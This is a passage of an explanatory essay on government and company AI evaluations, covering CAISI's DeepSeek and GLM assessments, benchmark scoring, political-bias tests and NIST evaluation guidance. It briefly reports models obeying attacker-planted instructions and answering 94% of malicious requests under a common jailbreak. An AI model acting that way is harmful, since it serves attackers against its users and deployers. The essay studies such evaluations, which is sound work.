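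Public thresholds wouldn't necessarily be stricter. A false alarm also hurts people outside the company, such as a patient whose doctor can't get an answer about a rare infection. If this harm brings the total loss from a false alarm to 10, the cut-off for society rises from 1% to about 9%, nearly the same as the company's own. Governments also have other aims. TuttoTech describes the political climate in the United States as favouring competitiveness and economic growth over regulation, and officials who see AI as a race between countries may count every delay as a serious loss.

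## The US government's evaluations of DeepSeek

Officials who see AI as a race between countries want to know who is ahead. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for answering this question. In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. According to CAISI, the benchmarks DeepSeek itself had reported placed the model only about two months behind.

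### The September 2025 report

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI also has to assess how "adversary" AI compares with American AI, how widely people use foreign systems, and whether those systems have security weaknesses or spread foreign influence.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every performance benchmark. An American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, also cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

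In the security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

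Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Axios quotes a congressman who hoped the report would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices.

"Far behind" fits some of the results much better than others. On Cybench, a hacking test, the best American model scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the scores were 90.2% and 89%. CAISI reprinted these scores in a later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

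In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes AI models without the usual restrictions, calls the report a political "hit piece". Hartford complains that outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks and that CAISI left out other open models (ones that anybody can download). The second complaint is only partly right, because CAISI did test gpt-oss, which is open. Hartford's best objection is that CAISI tested for Chinese bias but not for American bias, when a government in Brazil or India might want to know about both.

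This objection challenges CAISI's choice of question but doesn't show that it miscounted the answers. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones in one dataset, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so a company with English-speaking customers and one with Chinese-speaking customers could reasonably reach different verdicts on it.

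### Item response theory

For V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined the results of many benchmarks into one number. It used item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The theory treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

Here p is the chance that model i solves task j, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same logistic function that METR uses for its time horizons. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. METR measures difficulty by how long people take to do a task, whereas CAISI estimates ability and difficulty together from the record of which models solved which tasks. This version has one parameter per task, its difficulty, while more elaborate versions add others, such as how sharply a task separates strong models from weak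 ones.

The formula implies that the odds of success are e to the power θ − δ. If two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds is e to the power θ₁ − θ₂. So if the formula were exactly right, every set of tasks, whether hacking or algebra, would give the same gap between two models, apart from chance. This would come very close to independence of design.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

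| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| | PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
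| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

A single measure of ability doesn't fit the table very well. If V4 Pro solves 97% of a set of equally hard problems, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 will solve about 99%, but it solved 92% on OTIS-AIME. V4 Pro also beat Opus 4.6 on the other two mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience. These leads are small, and some may be luck. But Opus 4.6 leads by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, so the two models have different strengths.

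CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. That may be true for most models and tasks, but the overall score of a model as uneven as V4 Pro depends on the weight given to each domain. CAISI weighted the five domains equally and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks.

### Two months behind or eight?

CAISI compared the results in DeepSeek's technical report with those of American models and found V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's own suite, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

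DeepSeek itself put the gap at more than two months, reporting that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", a line Chris McGuire quotes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The two organisations' stated conclusions are therefore much closer to each other than their benchmarks suggest. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap felt larger than DeepSeek had admitted.

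One possible reason for the difference between the suites is that CAISI used tasks DeepSeek couldn't have trained on. CAISI describes two of its benchmarks as uncontaminated: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, and a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that few outsiders have seen. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified but by 16 on PortBench, which could mean that training on public tasks had inflated its SWE-bench score.

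But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern. It scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, while V4 Pro scored 74% and 44%. Perhaps both models had benefited from public tasks, or perhaps PortBench is harder and spreads models further apart. CAISI later described the hacking benchmark, where V4 Pro also did badly, as public. To find out how much secrecy matters, CAISI would need new private tasks of the same kind and difficulty as an existing public set.

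The choice of domains has a clearer effect. Hacking, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench make up half the weight of the nine benchmarks. The next table uses plain averages of the published percentages, which are cruder than CAISI's method but easier to check.

| Domains counted, with equal weights | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 63.1% | 70.7% |
| Software, sciences and mathematics | 79.1% | 81.6% |
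| Sciences and mathematics | 89.2% | 87.6% |

A security agency would have good reason to keep the hacking tasks. A university that wanted help with physics and mathematics could leave them out, and the same published percentages would then put V4 Pro slightly ahead, though the lead is too small to mean much.

The third possible reason is the way CAISI ran the tests. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, also attribute the large gap to hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. They object that CAISI gave the models only a command line, a simple loop and a fixed budget, instead of coding tools such as Claude Code, which models learn to use in training. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such differences. It also ran only part of the hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and used item response theory to estimate the rest.

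Better tools would help American models as well, so this criticism doesn't show that the measured gap is too large. Brand and Lambert want CAISI to test each model with the tools and prompts that suit it best, but they disagree about what this would reveal. Brand thinks open models are closer to the best closed ones than Lambert does.

### Did CAISI's aims affect its results?

CAISI says it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results, which is a valuable protection. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of winning any benchmark. A tester who runs 20 benchmarks and then picks which nine to publish can show one particular model losing all nine about three times out of four. If the tester fixes the nine beforehand, the chance is 1 in 512.

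Fixing a suite of tests in advance doesn't stop testers from choosing areas where they expect a particular result. CAISI had known since September 2025 that DeepSeek was weakest in software engineering and hacking. An agency with a national-security mandate would want to test hacking whichever models were ahead, so the choice isn't evidence of bad faith. But while the commitment is evidence that CAISI didn't adjust the tests to fit the results, it doesn't show that CAISI chose them independently of its aims.

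CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which suggests that CAISI set the model up properly. The check is less informative about the hacking and software tests, where the set-up affects scores more.

The findings on cost are better evidence that CAISI reported what it found. In September it concluded that a comparable American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best. In May it concluded that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. An agency that wanted only to promote American products would have had no reason to publish the May result.

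The size of DeepSeek's price advantage depends on which rival it is compared with. CAISI looked for an American model that performed about as well on public benchmarks and didn't cost much more per token (a small piece of text), and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. Michael Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes V4 as at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. The advantage also depends on the kind of job, because DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input but only about a fifth as much for input the model had already processed. This favours V4 Pro on long jobs that keep returning to the same text.

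The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. That is plausible, but it is hard to say which result it would favour. Lutnick used a large gap to advertise American dominance. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, presents DeepSeek as a profound threat and opens with an American executive's remark that the lead is "closer to three months" than 18. McGuire treats a lead of about seven months as a sign that export controls are working and argues for stricter ones. Someone who wants a tougher policy towards China can use either a large gap or a small one, so the politics alone gives little reason to think CAISI's figure is too high.

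### Other estimates of the gap

An eight-month gap is consistent with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison, it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Brand and Lambert read the same index as showing a gap of three to seven months since early 2025.

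A study by the UK's AI Security Institute put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the institute's estimate had been six to ten months. The study was about cyber capabilities, as its title, given by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, shows, though NDTV presents the result as a finding about AI in general. Clark also quotes the institute's remark that the gap was larger on some tests than on its narrow cyber tasks.

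The estimates disagree more about the trend. The Decoder took CAISI's chart to mean that the gap was growing, as did Brand and Lambert. The Decoder contrasts this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed fairly steady. Part of the disagreement may come from whether the gap is measured in points or in months. If American models gain 25 points a month, a lag of eight months equals 200 points. If they speed up to 40 points a month, the same eight-month lag equals 320 points.

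Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%. These figures are consistent with CAISI's, because a few percentage points can represent several months of progress when the best models already score near the top of a benchmark.

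### Evaluations since May 2026

Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall performance matched that of an American model from six months earlier, and that its hacking performance matched that of one from four months earlier. The overall gap had been eight months for V4 Pro, but some of the apparent narrowing could come from changes to the tests. CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak areas, and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

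The July report also partly met critics' requests, though CAISI didn't present it as a reply to them. CAISI printed Z.ai's claims beside its own findings and used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. It kept the simple agent set-up for most of the software and hacking tests. When measuring capability, it switched off some of the American models' safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute later did in its Zero Energy test. In one security result favourable to Z.ai, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

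Moonshot's Kimi K3 received two very different verdicts within days of its release in July. NDTV reports that it became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it far behind the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target program in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. It completed an attack on a small simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. Both verdicts may be right, because a model can be very good at writing software and much worse at breaking it. UK AISI and CAISI also warn that their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability is less certain than those for other models, because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

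CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's list of updates includes an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes, and the best models get about 67% right. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry when the company asked which area of national security to start with (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

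## Testing for political even-handedness

When CAISI counted how often Chinese models repeated Communist Party narratives, it was looking for one foreign government's slant. The US government also wants the models it buys from American companies to have no political slant. A test for that is hard to specify because people who disagree about politics often disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

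### What the government asks of vendors

The main rule is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It lets federal agencies buy only large language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and indicates uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it doesn't manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. Vendors can disclose such judgements through documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives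 before each conversation. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

Supporters of the order can point to real errors, such as its example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Those changes were inaccurate whatever one's politics. But DEI is the only dogma the order names, and its definition includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asks whether employers discriminate by race, a model that accurately summarises research using those concepts could satisfy the first principle but violate the second.

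The order's political aim was open. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump said that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Brookings contrasts this with President Biden's order on AI, which emphasised protection against unlawful discrimination, especially in the government's own use of AI. Trump described Biden's focus on equity as a toxic ideology. His administration thus regarded the Biden administration's safeguard against bias as a source of it.

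To apply the principles, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask each vendor for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model and its test results, guides for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Depending on how it plans to use the model, an agency can also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

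In its memo, OMB restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". This made the memo more independent than the order in wording but not in design, because the order remained in force. OMB also let a tool's intended use affect the criterion. It expected truth-seeking to matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, changed the wording more than once. The March 2026 draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), mentioned DEI again. It also let the government test models with its own benchmarks and keep these secret. In August, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and three other groups asked GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles from a revised draft.

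GSA mostly did so. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause replaces the neutrality requirements with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) explains that vendors may also have to supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists them. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

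The clause took effect on 19 October, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* says that GSA will follow it with formal rulemaking and another round of public comments. As of December 2026, the order and OMB's memo still require neutrality, while GSA's clause calls for objectivity and lets the government decide what counts as ideological.

### The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published

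Two leading vendors published bias tests in the autumn of 2025, between the order and OMB's memo. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. OpenAI took 100 topics from the main US parties' platforms and from cultural debates, and wrote five versions of a question on each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, the most liberal version includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the most conservative includes a claim that the country is being invaded. The neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

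Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

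OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on how often people ask about politics. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, nearly 1% of those could show signs of bias and the estimate would still be correct.

Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) a month later, as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). It describes a test of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposite political sides but ask for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better or they are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at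 least about 50% (Anthropic, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*).

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic separately measured how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused to answer. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

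Two rival models scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own, which is some evidence that the company's interests didn't decide the result. But Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, and GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It makes sense to test Claude the way its users encounter it, but GPT-5 might have done better if it had been given instructions too.

The averages can also hide large differences between topics, because Anthropic counted every pair equally. A model that was even-handed on 99% of pairs for 140 topics and on only 40% for the other ten would score about 95%. If those ten included abortion and gun control, many voters would call the model biased. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public.

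Graders can disagree too. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of a sample of pairs. But most pairs were even-handed, so the two would often have agreed by chance. Anthropic's chance-corrected figure for agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55) implies that they would have done so about 82% of the time. Their results differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely remarked that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a clearly better argument, while Sonnet 4.5 failed such pairs. Both models had the same written criteria but weighted parts of them differently.

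### One pair of requests, three definitions

In Anthropic's main measure, neutrality means equal treatment of both sides. It could also mean agreement with expert evidence, or equal satisfaction among users with different views. For example, an AI system might be asked for two essays, one arguing that a $20 minimum wage would cost a state jobs and the other that it wouldn't. Suppose that economists have published ten good studies of similar increases, of which eight found no noticeable loss of jobs and two found a loss, and that many conservatives distrust university economists. The table shows three ways of answering both requests, with invented approval rates.

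| Answers | Equal treatment? | Agrees with expert evidence? | Equal satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally persuasive essays, each citing two studies on its own side | Yes | No, because neither essay shows where most of the evidence points | No: 75% of liberals and 60% of conservatives approve |
| Two essays that both report the eight-to-two split | No, because one essay has to admit that most studies contradict it | Yes | No: 80% and 45% |
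| The first pair again, with interviews with worried employers added to the essay on job losses | No, because one essay has more support | No | Yes: 70% and 70% |

The three definitions conflict here because the evidence favours one side and the two groups trust different sources. If the studies had split five to five and everyone trusted economists, one pair of essays could meet all three. On a question purely about values, such as whether voting should be a legal duty, expert evidence may not favour either answer, so the second definition gives little guidance. So the conflict depends on the question, whereas the COMPAS standards conflict whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

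Each definition suits different people. A debating coach who wants practice speeches for both teams needs equal treatment. An official drafting a memo on the minimum wage needs to know about the eight studies, and a company that wants customers from both parties has reason to care about satisfaction. The executive order combines the first two definitions but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict. This omission matters most on questions where the parties dispute the facts.

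Equal satisfaction also needs a minimum level, because an answer that everybody hated would satisfy both groups equally.

### What happens when the measure or the rater changes

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) tested the third definition with 7,434 participants, who made 208,152 evaluations of 1,600 AI responses to 200 prompts taken from Reddit users. Every model except Grok got more approval on average from liberals than from conservatives. Approval was also lower when the prompt used charged language, which fits OpenAI's finding that charged questions produce more bias. Approval results can differ from those of Anthropic's test, on which Grok 4 scored about level with Gemini and Claude.

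The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in popular models. A small change to the prompt was enough to make many of the models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. That is useful to a company that wants trust, but users can trust a wrong answer.

Another approach is to compare a model's opinions with those of real people, but the result depends on which people are chosen. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with American legislators and judges, and also with voters, using a survey of 60,000 people and 46 questions on policy. Compared with the voters, every model fell on the Democratic side, and the models looked less moderate than they did when compared with the legislators and judges. Anyone who defines neutrality as being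 in the middle therefore has to choose the group whose middle counts as neutral.

Agreement among graders also doesn't prove that they are neutral, since graders who share a bias can agree perfectly. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three models from different parts of the political spectrum as judges. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91), but they didn't place a deliberately balanced answer exactly in the centre.

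Human raters are also an imperfect standard. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts judged whether answers were neutral, using samples of about 100 and 160. Their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, just above the study's minimum of 0.67. Their agreement on which way the non-neutral answers leaned was 0.65. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score of three model judges with that of three human volunteers on 100 responses. The correlation was 0.626, so the models' scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in the humans' scores. The responses came from the condition on which the model judges had agreed least, so agreement may be higher in other conditions.

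Tests built around two American parties may also miss bias in other countries. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study by Lerner and Yvon of how well models translate speeches in the European Parliament. The models translated the traditional left and right better than the radical left and the far right, and also translated the Greens poorly. A test that compared only one mainstream party on each side could show no bias.

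### Who decides which views count?

One defence of these tests is that a published definition can be useful wherever it came from. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used Claude, Grok and DeepSeek to judge encyclopedia articles, put a formal definition of neutrality in the prompt because an unstated one would make the judgements harder to interpret and compare. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, and admits that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". A conservative who suspects the company can rerun the test with another grader, reweight the topics or write new pairs of prompts. Publication helps outsiders find mistakes, though it doesn't prevent them. Eleven days after publishing its results, Anthropic corrected the share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%.

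The objection is that a test's makers have already made a political choice about which views deserve equal treatment before anyone can rerun it. OpenAI penalises one-sided answers only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for "most viewpoints". Some limit is unavoidable, since hardly anyone wants a model to give equal support to the claim that the Earth is flat. Taking topics from party platforms, as OpenAI partly did, means a company doesn't have to rely on its own opinions. But it lets a party make a claim legitimate by adopting it, and it leaves out people whose views neither party represents. A commenter on the forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* asks whether a model that scored in the exact middle of a political chart would be neutral or biased towards centrism.

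The objection is right about the choice of views, and publication doesn't resolve it. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true political neutrality is impossible, though developers can approximate it in several ways. Still, as with the conditional findings about GPQA Diamond, a socialist and a libertarian can both check whether a model gives similar help to each side on these 150 American topics.

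Checking a test requires access to it, and the government's approach has been weaker on this point than the companies'. Under GSA's March draft, a vendor could have lost a contract over a benchmark it had never seen, with no way to find out which views officials had counted as ideology.

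## Official protocols and independent evaluators

While GSA was drafting its contract clause, CAISI, the US government centre that had evaluated DeepSeek, was writing voluntary public guidance on AI benchmarks that a computer can mark. It released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The public could comment until 31 March, and an international guide published in July still cites the draft.

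NIST's draft guidance takes the aims of testing into account. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST wants evaluators to begin by writing down how people will use the results and which construct the test measures. In NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation*, testing is "driven by objectives that are typically organizational or socio-technical". An August draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own goals. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". In November NIST asked for comments on a further draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much better people perform a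 task with an AI system than without it.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) applied NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, to language models that recommend houses to buyers, to see whether the models steered people by race. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the alliance and 17 other organisations conclude that the highest-stakes decisions are about what to measure and why. An evaluator could follow the rest of the guidance perfectly and still miss discrimination. The organisations want NIST to recommend tests for discrimination wherever AI is used in areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice.

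Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls for reliability to become a standard objective alongside capability. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly. The comment points out that an agent that gets 90% of its tasks right may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. Both groups praised NIST's procedure and asked NIST to add something they cared about to the objectives.

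### One test for two clients

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote the July guide, *Best Practice*, for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore.

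Suppose such an evaluator is considering a benchmark of 400 short programs, each with one security flaw for a model to find. A software company wants to know which of several models would be best at checking its code, while a government department wants to know how much the models would help criminals break into computers.

The Network tells evaluators to begin with the reason for the test, because it "shapes every decision that follows". Next they should define the construct precisely, state what it leaves out and measure each skill separately. The company needs to know whether a model can find flaws in code like its own. The department also needs to know whether the model can exploit a flaw, so the evaluator would have to add a second set of tasks.

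The evaluator then surveys existing benchmarks and checks whether each one measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts some real outcome. These checks concern construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. A benchmark on which every leading model scores 98% is useless to the company because it doesn't distinguish between them. The department could still learn from it that all the models have a skill criminals might want.

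The Network's advice on protocol distinguishes between how models produce answers and how evaluators mark them. Evaluators should always mark every model in the same way, but whether they should also give every model the same prompts and settings depends on the objective. Testing a model with a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what it could do for a criminal who worked to find a better one. The table applies this advice to both clients.

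| Step | Choosing a model for the company | Estimating misuse for the department |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Finding flaws | Finding and exploiting flaws |
| Benchmark | Hard enough to separate the models | Tied to a way criminals might attack |
| Prompts and settings | Those the company would use | Those that bring out each model's best |
| Safeguards | On | Off, if attackers might get round them |
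| Score | Average accuracy | Success in at least one of many attempts |
| Marking | The same for every model | The same for every model |
| Questions for the final score | Unused until then | Unused until then |
| Records | Full logs and settings | Full logs and settings |

The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw on each attempt, while model B always finds the same 30% of the flaws and never finds the rest. B has the higher average accuracy. But if a criminal lets A try ten times and can check each answer, A has an 89% chance of finding any given flaw, because the chance of ten failures in a row is only 11%. B still finds only 30% of the flaws after ten attempts.

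The last three rows stay the same whatever the objective. Evaluators who adjust their prompts to improve a model's performance should use separate questions for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70 to 80% of them and keeping 20 to 30% for the end. With 400 programs, that could mean 4 for exploring, 296 for tuning and 100 for the final score. Without a separate set, evaluators can mistake a lucky result for a real improvement. If an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 questions, the model gets half the answers right on average, and chance affects each prompt independently, the best prompt will score about 59%. On fresh questions it would fall back to about 50%.

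These rules protect the independence of results, and a company and a regulator with opposed aims could both follow them, but they don't determine what counts as a correct answer. If a model points to the right line of code but misdescribes the flaw, the company might call that a failure because it can't use the answer to repair the program, while the regulator might call it a success because a skilled criminal could work out the rest. Either choice satisfies the rules as long as the evaluator applies it to every model.

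The Network also left how to interpret results out of its guide, so an evaluator who follows every step will have a trustworthy score but no threshold to judge it against.

### Recall and precision in hiring

The Network advises evaluators to consider business and policy objectives too, especially when they work for private firms. Its example is a tool that screens job applicants. Recall is the share of strong candidates that the tool lets through, and precision is the share of those it lets through who are strong. (Precision is the same quantity as the positive predictive value in the COMPAS dispute.)

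Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are strong candidates. A lenient version of a screening tool passes 300 people, including 95 of the strong ones, so its recall is 95% and its precision is 32%. A strict version passes 60 people, including 54 strong ones, so its recall is 54% and its precision is 90%. A hospital desperate for nurses would probably choose the lenient version, while a small firm with time for only a few interviews would choose the strict one.

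In the example, an evaluator openly fits a metric to a client's aim, which is more honest than presenting either metric as the natural one. But the applicants also have an interest in the result. The strict version rejects 46 strong candidates, and an evaluator who considers only the employer's objectives has no reason to count their loss. NFHA's request for tests of discrimination would make some of the applicants' interests part of the objective.

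### What the European Union requires

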